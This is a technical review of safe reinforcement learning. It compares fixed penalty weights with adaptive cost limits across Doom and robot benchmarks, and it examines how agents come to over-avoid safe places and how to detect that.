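| Task | Cost ignored | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather items, avoid lava | 51.6 / 173 | 45.6 / 92 | 32.7 / 19 | 25.9 / 6.0 | 19.8 / 2.1 |
| Descend a cave, avoid long falls | 243 / 476 | 242 / 408 | 242 / 399 | 197 / 2.3 | 205 / 1.2 |
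| Deliver weapons, avoid overloading | 9.7 / 109 | 8.2 / 9.1 | 3.0 / 1.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Collect health items, avoid poison | 50.8 / 52 | 49.5 / 50 | 45.5 / 23 | 18.3 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Shoot moving targets, spare bystanders | 78.6 / 41 | 72.4 / 41 | 70.1 / 33 | 64.8 / 25 | 39.0 / 8.6 |
| Blow up barrels, spare bystanders | 29.7 / 14 | 23.3 / 13 | 22.8 / 10 | 18.4 / 6.4 | 0.8 / 0.2 |

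The rewards for weights other than 1 are corrected here because the published ones seem to contain an error. In the cave, the published reward at a weight of 0.1 is 610, but an agent that ignores falls earns only 243. The figures make sense if the program added the whole cost back to the penalized reward instead of only the weighted cost. With a cost of 408, the corrected reward is 610 − 0.9 × 408 = 242. The same correction brings the reward in every other task below that of the agent that ignores cost.

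No single penalty weight suits all six tasks. A weight of 2 almost completely stops three of the agents from doing their tasks, yet the agent shooting at targets still kills more than eight bystanders per episode. A weight of 0.1 removes over 90% of the overloading for a modest loss of reward but has hardly any effect on the poison.

In the cave, the agent's behavior changes suddenly as the penalty weight rises, as the vent example predicts. The agent leaps to the bottom at weights of 0.1 and 0.5, but takes almost no damage at a weight of 1. Total reward can't explain why it still leaps at 0.5, because the leap earned only 242 − 0.5 × 399 = 42.5 after the penalty, while a careful agent in another set of runs earned 238 with almost no damage. Discounting might explain it, because the leap brings its reward almost at once. At a discount factor of 0.99, a descent spread over the episode's 525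 decisions would keep less than a fifth of its reward, so the careful descent would be worth about 45, close to the value of the leap.

A weight that works on one version of a task can also fail on a harder version. With a weight of 1, the agent collecting health items earned 28.2 on the easiest level in the main experiments but only 0.01 on the next level, which had fewer health items, more poison and periods of darkness. Even on the same level, two sets of runs of the weapon task with a weight of 1 produced average rewards of 5.5 and 0.1.

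But a penalty can also raise reward. Overloading slows the agent that delivers weapons, so penalizing overloading with a weight of 1 raised that agent's reward from 4.2 to 7.6 on the second level.

### A weight that adjusts itself

A designer who can say how much harm is tolerable can let the algorithm find the weight. The method uses a multiplier λ, which acts as the penalty weight. The algorithm looks for a policy π and a multiplier that solve

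max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

where J_r is the expected task return, J_c is the expected total cost and *d* is the cost limit. In practice, it alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

where C is the average cost in the latest batch of trips and α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is under it.

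In the vent example, if heat is discounted in the same way as reward, its total is 0.95 on the short route and 0.43 on the long one. Suppose the limit is 0.5, α is 0.1 and λ starts at zero. The robot takes the short route in the first batch, so λ rises to 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.045. Three more such batches bring λ to 0.18, which is above the threshold of 0.14, so the robot switches to the long route.

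The long route is 0.07 under the limit, so each batch now lowers the multiplier λ by 0.007. After six batches λ drops below the threshold again, and the robot goes back to the vent. In the long run it spends about 13% of its batches on the short route, which brings its average heat to exactly 0.5. This meets the limit, which applies to the average, but about one robot is lost in every 74 trips.

Only a limit of 0.43 would make the robot take the long route every time. With a limit half that size, it would do best to set out half the time and stay at the start the other half. A small error in the limit therefore shifts the balance of behavior slightly, whereas a small error in the weight may have no effect or change the robot's route completely.

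Unlike a weight, a limit doesn't have to change with the goal's value. If that value rises to 10, the same limit still works, and λ climbs further, to about 1.41. At 0.045 per batch, the climb takes 32 batches instead of four, and the robot passes the vent on every trip until then.

Real learners' costs also swing above and below the limit. A common remedy is to replace the simple update, which responds only to the accumulated excess, with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The PID controller also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, so it can adjust the multiplier before a large excess builds up.

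### Limits against fixed weights

In the Doom tasks, the PID method kept close to its cost limits and usually earned more reward than the other methods that also kept close to them. Judging by where the costs settled, the limits appear to have been about 50 in the lava, cave and weapon tasks and about 5 in the rest. With health items, the PID agent earned a reward of 38.2 with a cost of 4.9 in the main experiments, compared with 28.2 and 6.8 for the fixed weight of 1. With barrels, the PID agent's reward was slightly lower than the fixed weight's (26.5 compared with 27.6), but its cost was also lower (5.3 compared with 8.5).

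Fixed penalty weights sometimes did better than the PID agent. In one set of runs in the cave, a weight of 1 gave a reward of 238 with almost no damage, while the PID agent earned 232 and lost 44 points of health. In the weapon task, a weight of 0.1 kept over 90% of the PID agent's reward at less than a fifth of its cost. An agent with a cost limit of 50 gains nothing by reducing its cost to 10, even if that would sacrifice little reward, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding further reductions.

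Both approaches fell far short of what is possible in some tasks. A human player who delivered weapons earned a reward of 18.6 at a cost of 43, about twice the PID agent's reward at a slightly lower cost. Tomilin and colleagues observed that the human got rid of heavy weapons when carrying them would add to the cost, which none of the agents learned to do. Safe agents may therefore lose some reward because they learn poorly, not because safety requires it.

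*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests simulated robots instead of game characters. It runs eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a limit of 25 per episode, and compares a single fixed weight, 1, with several methods that use the limit. The table shows four of the tasks at the easiest level, again with reward first and cost second. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can change the policy and has its own multiplier.

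| Task | Cost ignored | Fixed weight 1 | Simple multiplier | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking under a speed limit | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,221 / 1.0 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 228 / 3.1 |
| Rolling robot reaching goals among hazards | 36.6 / 100.4 | 27.1 / 10.2 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 37.2 / 25.1 |
| Six-legged robot walking with two feet raised | 16.8 / 59.5 | 8.6 / 23.0 | 15.5 / 9.6 | 0.4 / 1.6 |
| Rolling robot pushing a block among hazards | 64.5 / 227.7 | 26.9 / 150.8 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 64.3 / 24.4 |

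The same weight brought the humanoid's cost down to 1.0 but left the block-pushing robot's at 150.8, six times the limit. The block-pushing robot also lost more than half its reward, although a robot trained with FOCOPS stayed within the limit and lost almost none. But the humanoid trained with FOCOPS barely learned to walk, so the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice between a weight and a limit.

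The gap widened at harder levels. The fixed weight stayed within the limit in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. The simple multiplier exceeded the limit in only one of the 24 combinations of task and level, with a cost of 25.3. But its rewards at the hardest level were often poor. In the rolling robot's goal-reaching task, it earned 7.0, while FOCOPS earned 63.6 with a cost just over the limit.

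This comparison somewhat favors the limit methods because the experimenters trained them with the same limit they later used to judge them, whereas the penalty weight of 1 was unrelated to that limit. A weight tuned separately for each task would have done better, but finding it would take many training runs.

Ordinary learning settings also affected the results. PPO restricts how much each update can change the policy. When the experimenters tightened this restriction, the simple multiplier's reward for pushing the block rose from 25 to 81, with the cost still at the limit. With most settings they tried, the cost stayed near the limit while the reward varied widely. A multiplier therefore controls average cost more reliably than it produces good performance on the task.

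### When no harm is acceptable

For harm that destroys the robot, the obvious limit is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that under the multiplier rule λ can then never fall, because costs are never negative and so neither is C − d. If λ becomes too large early in training, while the agent is still clumsy, it stays too large.

In a stricter version of the Doom tasks, a violation ended the episode or wiped out most of the agent's progress. Agents trained with either the fixed weight or the simple multiplier learned to do nothing in most of these tasks. The agent collecting health items earned 0.01 with either method, compared with 18.1 when it ignored the cost. The exception was the cave, where the multiplier agent learned to reach the bottom without falling. It earned 194, while the others ended their episodes with their first leap and earned less than 40.

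In an earlier study, *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) examined why limit methods often fail to reach zero violations. They trained simulated robots in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark, using a multiplier method and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep every policy update within the limit. Both methods brought the average cost down to 0.5 when that was the limit, but when the limit was zero, both still had some violations at the end of training.

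They first tried limits below zero. At −1, CPO eliminated violations but lost much of its reward, because it could never meet the limit and so optimized only for lower cost. The multiplier method behaved about the same as before.

They then suspected the cost signal, which was zero until the robot actually entered a hazard. They replaced it with a cost for every step toward the nearest hazard:

c(sₜ) = max(D(sₜ₋₁) − D(sₜ), 0)

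where D is the distance to that hazard. A step from 50 cm to 40 cm away costs 10 cm and a step back costs nothing. The robot gets no refund for moving away, unlike in potential-based shaping. The formula also charges as much for approaching from 3 meters to 2 as for covering the last meter before a collision.

CPO quickly reached zero violations with this cost, but its reward suffered. The multiplier method ended with nearly zero violations and a satisfactory reward. He et al. concluded that a cost that suits one algorithm may harm another. None of their other hand-designed costs achieved both zero violations and a satisfactory reward.

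They therefore evolved a cost function, a small neural network with 41 parameters, and added its output to the original cost. They began with 50 random networks, trained a CPO agent and a multiplier agent with each, and kept the 10% of networks that led to the fewest violations. If more than 10% achieved zero violations, they kept those with the highest rewards. They created the next generation by adding noise to the surviving networks' parameters or rescaling them.

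The search used only one task, in which a simple robot reached goals among hazardous areas. Agents trained with the evolved cost on different tasks, robots and types of obstacle still had zero violations after training, and their rewards were comparable to those of agents without it. He and colleagues attribute this to a cost that responds to nearby hazards and gives frequent feedback, two qualities that also make a graded sensor penalty useful. The search takes a lot of computation, with 100 complete training runs per generation, and early candidates may produce very unsafe robots, so it should be run in a simulator.

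Wagner and colleagues changed the algorithm and left the cost as it was. Their method estimates the largest reduction in cost that a small policy update could achieve, then requires a fixed fraction of it, usually 75%. If the largest possible reduction is 4, the algorithm considers only updates that cut the cost by at least 3 and picks the one that most improves the reward. They proved that an idealized version reaches the lowest possible cost in any finite problem, and the highest reward available at that cost.

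Wagner and colleagues' method reduced the conflict between safety and reward but did not remove it. With the rolling robot on the most crowded maps, 68% of episodes were free of violations and the average reward was 2.4. CPO's robot was safer, with 86% of episodes free of violations, but its average reward of −1.5 made it useless. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when the agent is in use. They did not test the evolved cost function, so it is unclear whether it would have closed the gap.

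### Spreading one stop signal over many steps

Both approaches need a cost for individual steps, but a human supervisor might press a stop button only when something goes wrong. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, turn such stop signals into a cost for each step. Their agent learns entirely from recordings.

A neural network reads each recording from the beginning and predicts, after every step, whether the trip will end in a stop. The penalty for a step is the change in this prediction. Suppose the prediction goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 on a trip that the supervisor stopped. The penalties for the four steps are then 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.5, and a correction of 0.1 on the last step brings the total to exactly 1. On a trip without a stop, the total is exactly 0. If the car gets too close to another vehicle and then backs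 off, the prediction falls, which cancels the penalty for the approach.

Because the totals match those of the original signals, the same policies meet any limit before and after the change, even if the network predicts badly. The same kind of cancellation makes potential-based shaping harmless. But the proof assumes costs are not discounted. With discounting, moving a cost to an earlier step makes it slightly larger, so the totals match only approximately.

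They tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical danger zone. The recordings came from policies that ignored safety, and an automatic monitor stopped each run at the first unsafe step. The new costs reduced violations about fivefold. On the highway, the violation rate was also less affected than the alternatives' when they shifted the stop signals by up to 15 steps or reversed a fifth of the labels.

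The highway agent's task reward was not significantly lower than that of an agent that ignored safety (p = 0.35), although a test on so few training runs could easily miss a moderate loss. The car's behavior also depended heavily on the limit. It kept moving forward at a safe distance from other traffic under an intermediate limit, but left the highway under a tight one. The robot arm similarly stayed well away from the danger zone, even when this meant failing to reach its target. Better step costs made the limit easier to learn from, but the designer still had to work out where to set it.

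### Choosing the limit

A good limit can be hard to find. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (Ge and Fan, 2024) notes that a limit below what the task requires makes training unstable, while a generous one has no effect on the policy.

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues tried limits of 15, 25 and 35 with the simple multiplier, which adapted to all three. Lowering the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than raising it by 10 increased it. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 for the existing methods, the agents on the easier tasks used the allowance and became much less safe, with little improvement in reward.

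So and colleagues train the agent with many starting cost budgets instead of choosing one limit in advance. The agent's state includes its remaining budget, which falls by each step's cost. After training, the program searches for the smallest starting budget with which the agent can still reach its goal safely. For the vent robot, this would be just enough heat for the long route, so the robot would take that route without anyone setting a weight or a limit.

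This works only if the designer wants the agent to finish the task at the lowest possible cost. A robot trained this way would take a hundred-step detour to avoid a trace of warmth. The theory also assumes that each action has a predictable result, so it doesn't cover a vent that destroys one robot in ten.

Their experiments are the most relevant to sparse rewards, since the Doom and CRAX tasks mostly reward progress along the way. They trained agents to reach a goal, avoid unsafe regions and keep down another cost, such as energy. With a reward only at the goal, agents with fixed weights or ordinary limits rarely reached it safely, and larger weights generally made success even rarer. In tests with added distance-based shaping, the new method matched the best success rates at up to 57% lower cost. It also beat every combination of weights in an extensive search, which suggests that better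 tuning would not have made fixed weights perform as well.

### Limits during training

A cost limit describes the policy the designer wants at the end of training. The multiplier rises only after the agent exceeds the limit, so the agent must cause some harm before the method can correct it. In the vent example, with a limit of 0.5, the robot passes the vent throughout the first four batches. If each batch contains 100 trips, about 40 robots burn before the first detour.

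CRAX measures this harm as the average amount by which the cost exceeds the limit during training, divided by the limit. For the humanoid with a speed limit, one popular method averaged more than 1, meaning that its average excess was larger than the cost limit itself. Three of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues examined exceeded the cost limit on this task during training, but all four met it at the end, so a table of final results would show them as equally safe. The PID version of the multiplier exceeded the limit by less than the simple version in every task where either did so.

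A new agent that learns from recordings does not commit these violations during training, but another agent already committed them when the recordings were made. Gelo and colleagues generated 5,000 episodes for each task with policies that ignored safety, and the highway recordings contained frequent collisions.

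## Why do agents avoid too much, and how can it be detected?

Even with a well-chosen penalty weight or cost limit, an agent may avoid places that are safe. It gathers no evidence about the places it avoids, so a mistaken belief that one is dangerous can last indefinitely. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, hot or cold.

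### Why false alarms last

Suppose a robot can cross a safe cell or detour around it, and its heat sensor gives a false alarm on 20% of visits to the cell. The robot tries the cell once, then always takes whichever route looks better. A fifth of robots trained this way get a false alarm on that first visit and never enter the cell again.

Letting the other robots take more readings makes this slightly worse. Suppose each robot keeps crossing the cell until its alarms outnumber its clear readings, and then avoids it. A fifth of the robots still give up after the first visit, and a few more give up later after a run of false alarms. In total, 0.2/0.8 = 25% of the robots end up avoiding a safe cell.

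Robots recover from missed alarms because they keep visiting the cell. If the cell is dangerous and the sensor misses the danger on 20% of visits, a fifth of the robots get a clear reading on their first visit. They then return, with an 80% chance of an alarm each time. Under the same rule, every robot that survives long enough stops visiting the cell, after 1.7 visits on average.

This effect is a drawback of the fast learning that makes sensor penalties attractive. Denrell and March concluded that slower or less precise learning makes a learner more willing to try risky and new options, but also more likely to persist with bad ones. If each robot takes three readings and decides by majority, the share that wrongly avoid the safe cell falls from 20% to about 10%, and with five readings to about 6%. But if the cell is dangerous and destroys one visitor in ten, three visits destroy 27% of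 the robots and five destroy 41%.

The bias remains even if the learner only cuts back its visits, as Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In one example, outcomes average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples two of them, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The mean final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. This happens because ten more outcomes shrink a first average of +1 to about 1/6, while one more outcome shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −2/3.

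The bias grows in proportion to the noise, so in this example it reaches −0.71 when the standard deviation is 5. Denrell proved a similar result for learners that move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new outcome, much as temporal-difference learning does. Even ideal Bayesian learners, whose beliefs are correct on average, end up too pessimistic more than half the time when outcomes and prior beliefs follow normal distributions. The bias in simple averages disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling, but an agent that completely avoids a place collects no more samples there.

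*Hot Stove Effect*, an online overview of this research, cites evidence from people, including a finding that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This fits the theory, although those managers may have learned something true about risk. The overview also notes that friends and bosses often lead people to try things they would otherwise avoid, a correction that a robot gets only if its designer arranges it.

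### Learning from pain that doesn't come

What an agent learns when it returns to a place it fears depends on how strongly it responds to the absence of harm. Jepma, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain*, studied this in 83 volunteers. Each volunteer chose 144 times between two options, either of which might deliver painful heat to the lower leg. The chance of pain from each option drifted over time, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

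Jepma and colleagues fitted a model in which each choice moves the expected chance of pain, *p*, toward the outcome:

*p* ← *p* + α(outcome − *p*)

The outcome is 1 for pain and 0 for no pain. The model fitted better with a separate learning rate α for each outcome. Among volunteers who took a placebo, the typical rate was 0.72 after pain and 0.32 after no pain.

With those rates, someone who expects pain 20% of the time and then gets burned raises that expectation to 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.78. They then need four pain-free choices to bring it back below 0.20, compared with two if both rates were 0.72. The difference in rates also biases someone who never stops sampling. If an option hurts 20% of the time, their expected chance of pain eventually averages 0.36.

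Jepma and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference in 23 people from an earlier experiment, with rates of 0.62 and 0.44. Levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, both removed the difference by raising only the rate for avoided pain. But volunteers on the drugs received about as much pain as the others, possibly because their choices also became more random.

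This bias is separate from the hot stove effect, and the two could add up. The volunteers could learn from the absence of pain only for the option they had just chosen. Ordinary temporal-difference learning uses the same learning rate for good and bad surprises, so a robot doesn't have this bias unless its designer builds it in, but the robot still has to visit a place to learn that nothing happens there.

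### Getting the agent to look again

One remedy is optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as better than its current estimate. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a maze much like the vent example. The short path usually has a cost of 2, but the cost is 20 if a guard is there. The long path always has a cost of 4. The agent has to keep the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes under a limit of 5, so it should take the long path.

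An agent that considered only average cost always took the short path. A standard cautious agent often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long path and then exploring it too little to correct the estimate.

The optimistic version trains several cost estimators and explores as if the true cost were their average estimate minus a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation. Suppose two estimators put the cost of the long path at 4 and 8. The average, 6, is over the limit, but the standard deviation is 2, and subtracting twice that gives an optimistic cost of 2, so the agent tries the path. As the agent gathers evidence, the estimates converge and the amount subtracted shrinks. The final policy uses the ordinary cautious estimates.

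| Chance of a guard | Cautious agent finds the long path | Optimistic agent finds the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% of runs | 100% of runs |
| 10% | 30% of runs | 80% of runs |

With ten runs per condition, neither difference is conclusive alone, but both are in the same direction. The improvement was much smaller in a standard robot navigation task, where average reward rose from 33.8 to 34.2 at one level of caution and from 32.1 to 32.8 at a stricter one. An optimistic agent also enters places that may really be dangerous, and McCarthy and colleagues do not guarantee safety during training.

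A designer can also plan the return visits. Most training programs for robot navigation move the robot to a new scene as soon as it hits something. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead let a simulated robot continue in the same scene until its second collision. Each collision still carried a penalty of 10. After the same amount of training, the robot's success rate, averaged over ten runs, was 96% on the training map and 80% on an unfamiliar one, compared with 93% and 74% with immediate resets. Any collision or timeout counted as a failure in these tests, so the robot couldn't have improved its score by standing still.

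*SEA-Nav* (2026) describes a more deliberate schedule for handling a four-legged robot's collisions during training. Early on, the robot usually continues after a collision. As it gets better at reaching goals, the program more often ends the episode and restarts the robot from just before the collision so that it can practice avoiding that obstacle.

Both methods return the robot to places where it was harmed, but correcting false alarms requires returning it to places where it was penalized without being harmed. Some simulated episodes could start in those places, for example. The robot must also remember its earlier readings. If it relied only on the latest reading and revisited an avoided cell on 5% of trips, it would still avoid a safe cell 83% of the time, because each false alarm would keep it away for 25 trips on average.

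A penalty can still affect the robot's estimates after it has been faded out during training. If the estimate for a cell is −0.5 and the robot never goes back, the estimate stays at −0.5 after the penalty has gone. The designer therefore has to fade the penalty while the robot is still exploring, or combine fading with planned visits. An algorithm that reuses stored experience must also recalculate the old rewards, or it will keep learning from penalties that no longer apply.

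Some designers do the reverse and start with a small penalty. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026), the reward for progress shrinks to zero during training while the penalties for collisions and leaving the road grow, so the agents learn to reach their goals before they face stricter penalties. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, give an agent a similar head start by searching for successful movements before training begins. They are concerned that robots otherwise explore too little in tasks such as pushing and flipping objects. A head start may make an agent less likely to give up before it has learned the task, but it doesn't correct a false alarm late in training.

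### A racing robot that avoided the walls

A task may also go better without a sensor penalty. In *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and Eskandarian (2025) trained a small simulated car to race around a walled track. They first rewarded it for using the throttle and penalized it for collisions and for being close to a wall. The proximity penalty kept the car too far from the walls, which slowed its laps because fast driving requires passing close to the inside of each corner.

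The reward that worked best in simulation was the square of the throttle setting, which ran from 0 to 1. Collisions carried no penalty, but touching a wall ended the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that crashed at full speed could therefore lose up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in future reward. The car learned to take corners much as professional racing drivers do, without hitting the walls.

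Sivashangaran and colleagues call this reward sparse, but the car receives it at every step. With a reward only at the finish line, an untrained car would lose nothing by crashing, and removing the penalty would also remove the car's early warning. The paper gives no lap times for the two rewards, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

### Danger scores for simulated drivers

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example of how over-avoidance can look like safety. Tetteh and Fleming wanted to warn simulated drivers of collisions in advance using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. They started with the simple multiplier method and a cost limit of 25 per episode.

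They compared images of the road with four descriptions of safe driving and four of danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The safe-driving score became a small bonus in the reward, and a confidence gate shrank this bonus when the safe-driving and danger scores were close. The formula that updates the multiplier used the danger score, averaged over each round of training. The driving agents did not receive the images as input.

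The table gives the share of test episodes that ended in a catastrophe, which Tetteh and Fleming define as a total cost above 100. The final column gives a 95% confidence interval for the change, in percentage points. The first three rows are driving tasks with increasingly dense traffic and larger maps.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Without image scores | With image scores | Interval for the change |
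|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Car among puddles and a moving box | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The danger score can't explain the improvement in the hard setting, because it barely affected the multiplier. In a separate racing task, for example, the score averaged 0.624. The formula subtracted 0.5 and multiplied the result by 0.01, which tightened the limit of 25 by about 0.001. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the multiplier without the danger score, it changed by at most 0.0004 in any run.

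The bonus was also a poor guide to danger. In sample videos from the hard setting, the gate was typically between 0.90 and 0.98 of its maximum, so the drivers received nearly the full bonus whatever was happening on the road.

Some of the improvement may have come from drivers doing less. In the hard setting, 28.6% of episodes with the image scores had zero cost but a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without the scores. These episodes cannot be catastrophes, and excluding them gives catastrophe rates of 19.4/71.4 = 27% with the scores and 31.6/94.8 = 33% without, a gap about half the size of the original. This correction is rough because the situations where drivers did little may have been easier or harder than average.

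Average return didn't reveal the problem, since it improved from −653 to −468 in the hard setting even with the bonus excluded. In these driving tasks, runs with higher costs almost always had lower returns (a correlation of −0.995), so an agent could raise its return by doing less and crashing less.

Tetteh and Fleming are cautious about their results. When they trained the same system again in the hard setting with five runs, the catastrophe rate was 27.6% instead of 19.4%, a difference not much smaller than the improvement they had measured. With only three runs per method, their exact test couldn't have produced a p-value below 0.05 for the increase in the easy setting. The test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios, and traffic and map size changed together, so the results don't show which of them mattered. They also didn't test the bonus and the gate separately.

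### Did the scores rise before collisions?

Tetteh and Fleming measured lead time in the racing task, where a car follows a walled track with 200 barriers. For each step without contact, they checked whether a collision followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps is 1.6 seconds). They then calculated how often a score was higher on a step that led to a collision than on one that didn't. This figure would be 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect warning.

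Results for the gate, the safe-driving score, the danger score and the difference between the two scores ranged from 15% to 49.7% across two policies, all six time spans and two ways of scaling the scores. Simply counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 51% to 61%, because collisions tended to come late.

On average, the danger score was therefore slightly lower before a collision. It hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.0065 around an average of 0.626. The gate distinguished steps with contact from steps without contact at 78% on this track, but Tetteh and Fleming had tuned it on the same images. They did not measure lead time in the other driving tasks.

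Even a perfect warning would not have helped the multiplier respond to a particular car cutting in, because averaging over a round of 20,000 steps removes the order of events. A penalty on each step would keep that information.

The racing task also shows that a low cost can be misleading. In 1,000 test episodes, no car completed any of the track's seven stages. Across six methods, average cost and average distance traveled had a correlation of 0.98, so the methods that seemed safer were mostly those whose cars had hardly moved.

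That correlation depends heavily on two methods whose cars drove much farther than the rest. Across individual episodes, it was only 0.38. Distance also doesn't fully explain the differences in cost, since the method that drove farthest had a cost of about 60 per unit of distance, while the one with the lowest cost had about 7. But the cars that went farther may have reached parts of the track with more barriers, so the difference doesn't prove that the slower cars drove more safely.

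### Measurements that expose over-avoidance

The simplest check is to report task return without any penalty or bonus. The table shows this return for three vent robots, each of which has learned the best policy for its own penalty weight.

| Penalty weight | Return used in training | Task return | Trips that reach the goal | Robots destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 90% | 10% |
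| 0.5 | 0.483 | 0.698 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The same number of robots are destroyed with weights of 0.5 and 2, but task return shows that one robot does its job and the other never leaves the start. Bonuses can also hide a failure. One of Tetteh and Fleming's racing methods had an average return of 31.8 late in training, but only 0.06 when they tested it without the image bonus.

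Task return can itself include penalties for crashes, as it apparently did in the driving tasks, so a designer should also report progress alongside harm, using measures such as distance traveled, stages completed and the share of episodes in which the agent did almost nothing. *IMAGINE* (2026) trained groups of agents to explore simulated indoor spaces, subtracting 3 from the reward for each collision and ending the episode. The agents learned to stay still, which would have looked like success if only collisions had been counted.

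Combining progress and harm into one score can hide the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues define a navigation score that gives −1 for both a collision and a timeout. An idle robot scores poorly, but a designer can't tell from the score whether a robot is too timid or too reckless. Counting successes, harmful failures and harmless failures separately is better.

A more direct test is to build a false-alarm zone, where the sensor reads high but nothing can harm the agent. If a sunlit patch replaced the vent, for example, the short route would be worth 0.857. A robot that still took the long route would lose 0.159 of task return on every trip. A robot with only a thermometer can't distinguish sunlight from a vent, so avoiding both may be the best it can do. If the robot also has a camera that could show the difference, avoiding both suggests that it hasn't learned to use the camera.

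Training many robots in the same zone can help show why robots avoid it. If all of them do, the penalty or the sensor is probably at fault, but if only about a fifth do, early false alarms are more likely. Averaging over training runs hides this pattern, so it helps to look at each run separately. In Tetteh and Fleming's hard setting, most of the episodes in which drivers achieved little came from two of the ten runs.

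The designer can also reduce or remove the penalty and see what changes. The robot has to keep training afterward, because changing the penalty has no effect on a finished policy. This training is preferably done in a simulator, with some forced visits to the places the robot avoids. If lowering the vent robot's penalty weight from 2 to 0.5 raises its task return from 0 to 0.698 and no robots burn, the old penalty was too large. If removing the remaining penalty then raises task return by another 0.073 but destroys one robot in ten, the designer may decide that the avoidance was worth the lower return.

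Another option is to train a second agent without the penalty from the beginning, keeping everything else the same. In the racing task, 8.0% of episodes with the image scores were catastrophes. Among agents without the scores, the rate was 2.5% for one with closely matched settings and 18.3% for one with different settings. The scores therefore looked harmful compared with the first agent and helpful compared with the second. Tetteh and Fleming drew no conclusion about safety from either comparison, because the matched agent had only two training runs and none of the cars they tested for progress had completed a stage.
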